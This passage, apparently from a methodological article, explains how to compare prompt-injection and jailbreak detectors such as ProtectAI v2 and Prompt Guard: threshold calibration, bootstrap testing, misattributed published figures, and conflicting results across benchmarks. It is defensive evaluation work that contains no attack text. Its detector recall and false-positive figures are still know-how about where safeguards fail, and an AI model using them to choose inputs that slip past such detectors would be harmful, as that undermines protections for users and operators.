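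The test also treats both detectors' thresholds as fixed. A paired bootstrap can account for variation from calibration if the evaluator also resamples the calibration inputs and resets both thresholds in each round. If the detectors' realised FPRs still differ noticeably on the test set, the higher recall may come only from a less strict threshold. The evaluator should then report recall over a range of thresholds instead of calling one detector better.

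### When there are only published figures

When nobody can rerun the detectors because a product is closed or a dataset is private, the reader should first check that each figure is attributed to the right system and metric. The first preprint by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş gave the rule engine's results as those of the whole defence, an error they later corrected. They also found that a paper on another defence had listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false-positive rates, when these were the shares of benign inputs that the defence had let through. That table has since been corrected too, but anyone who copied the numbers earlier may still be citing them.

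A difference between two studies' results is rarely large enough to rank two detectors. The recall of ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold ranges from 0% to 100% across the data in the table. If one paper reports 60% recall for one detector and another paper reports 85% for a different detector, the choice of attacks could account for the whole gap.

Comparisons between detectors are more reliable when the figures come from the same study. On Fomin's corpus, ProtectAI v2 caught 73.6% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 4.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B as a judge caught 60.0% at 4.4%. ProtectAI v2 is therefore better on those inputs, however one weighs missed attacks against false positives. The two results come from slightly different samples, since the recall of Fomin's own probe on jailbreaks differs by three points between them, but the gap between the detectors is much larger, at 13.6 points.

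Even a very clear result of this kind can't be carried over to other data, though. In Rai's test, ProtectAI v2 has about the same recall as Meta's first Prompt Guard and about a tenth of its FPR, 7.0% against 69.0%. At a 1% FPR, Jacob and colleagues found that Prompt Guard had the higher recall, 12.8% against 2.0%. Liu also found Prompt Guard ahead on AgentDojo and BIPIA, but behind on τ-bench, where it scored 2.9% against ProtectAI v2's 10.1%. Studies therefore disagree about which detector is better, as well as about Prompt Guard's recall. A reader with no data of their own has to go by the study whose inputs most resemble their traffic.

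Published figures are most useful for ruling a detector out. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 has a 66.9% FPR on τ-bench, which makes it unusable on similar outputs, however well it does on emails or web pages. Raising the threshold to bring the FPR down to 1% doesn't solve the problem, because the detector then catches only 10.1% of the attacks. An operator whose agent reads similar database records can therefore rule out ProtectAI v2 without testing it, but would still have to test whichever detector they chose instead.
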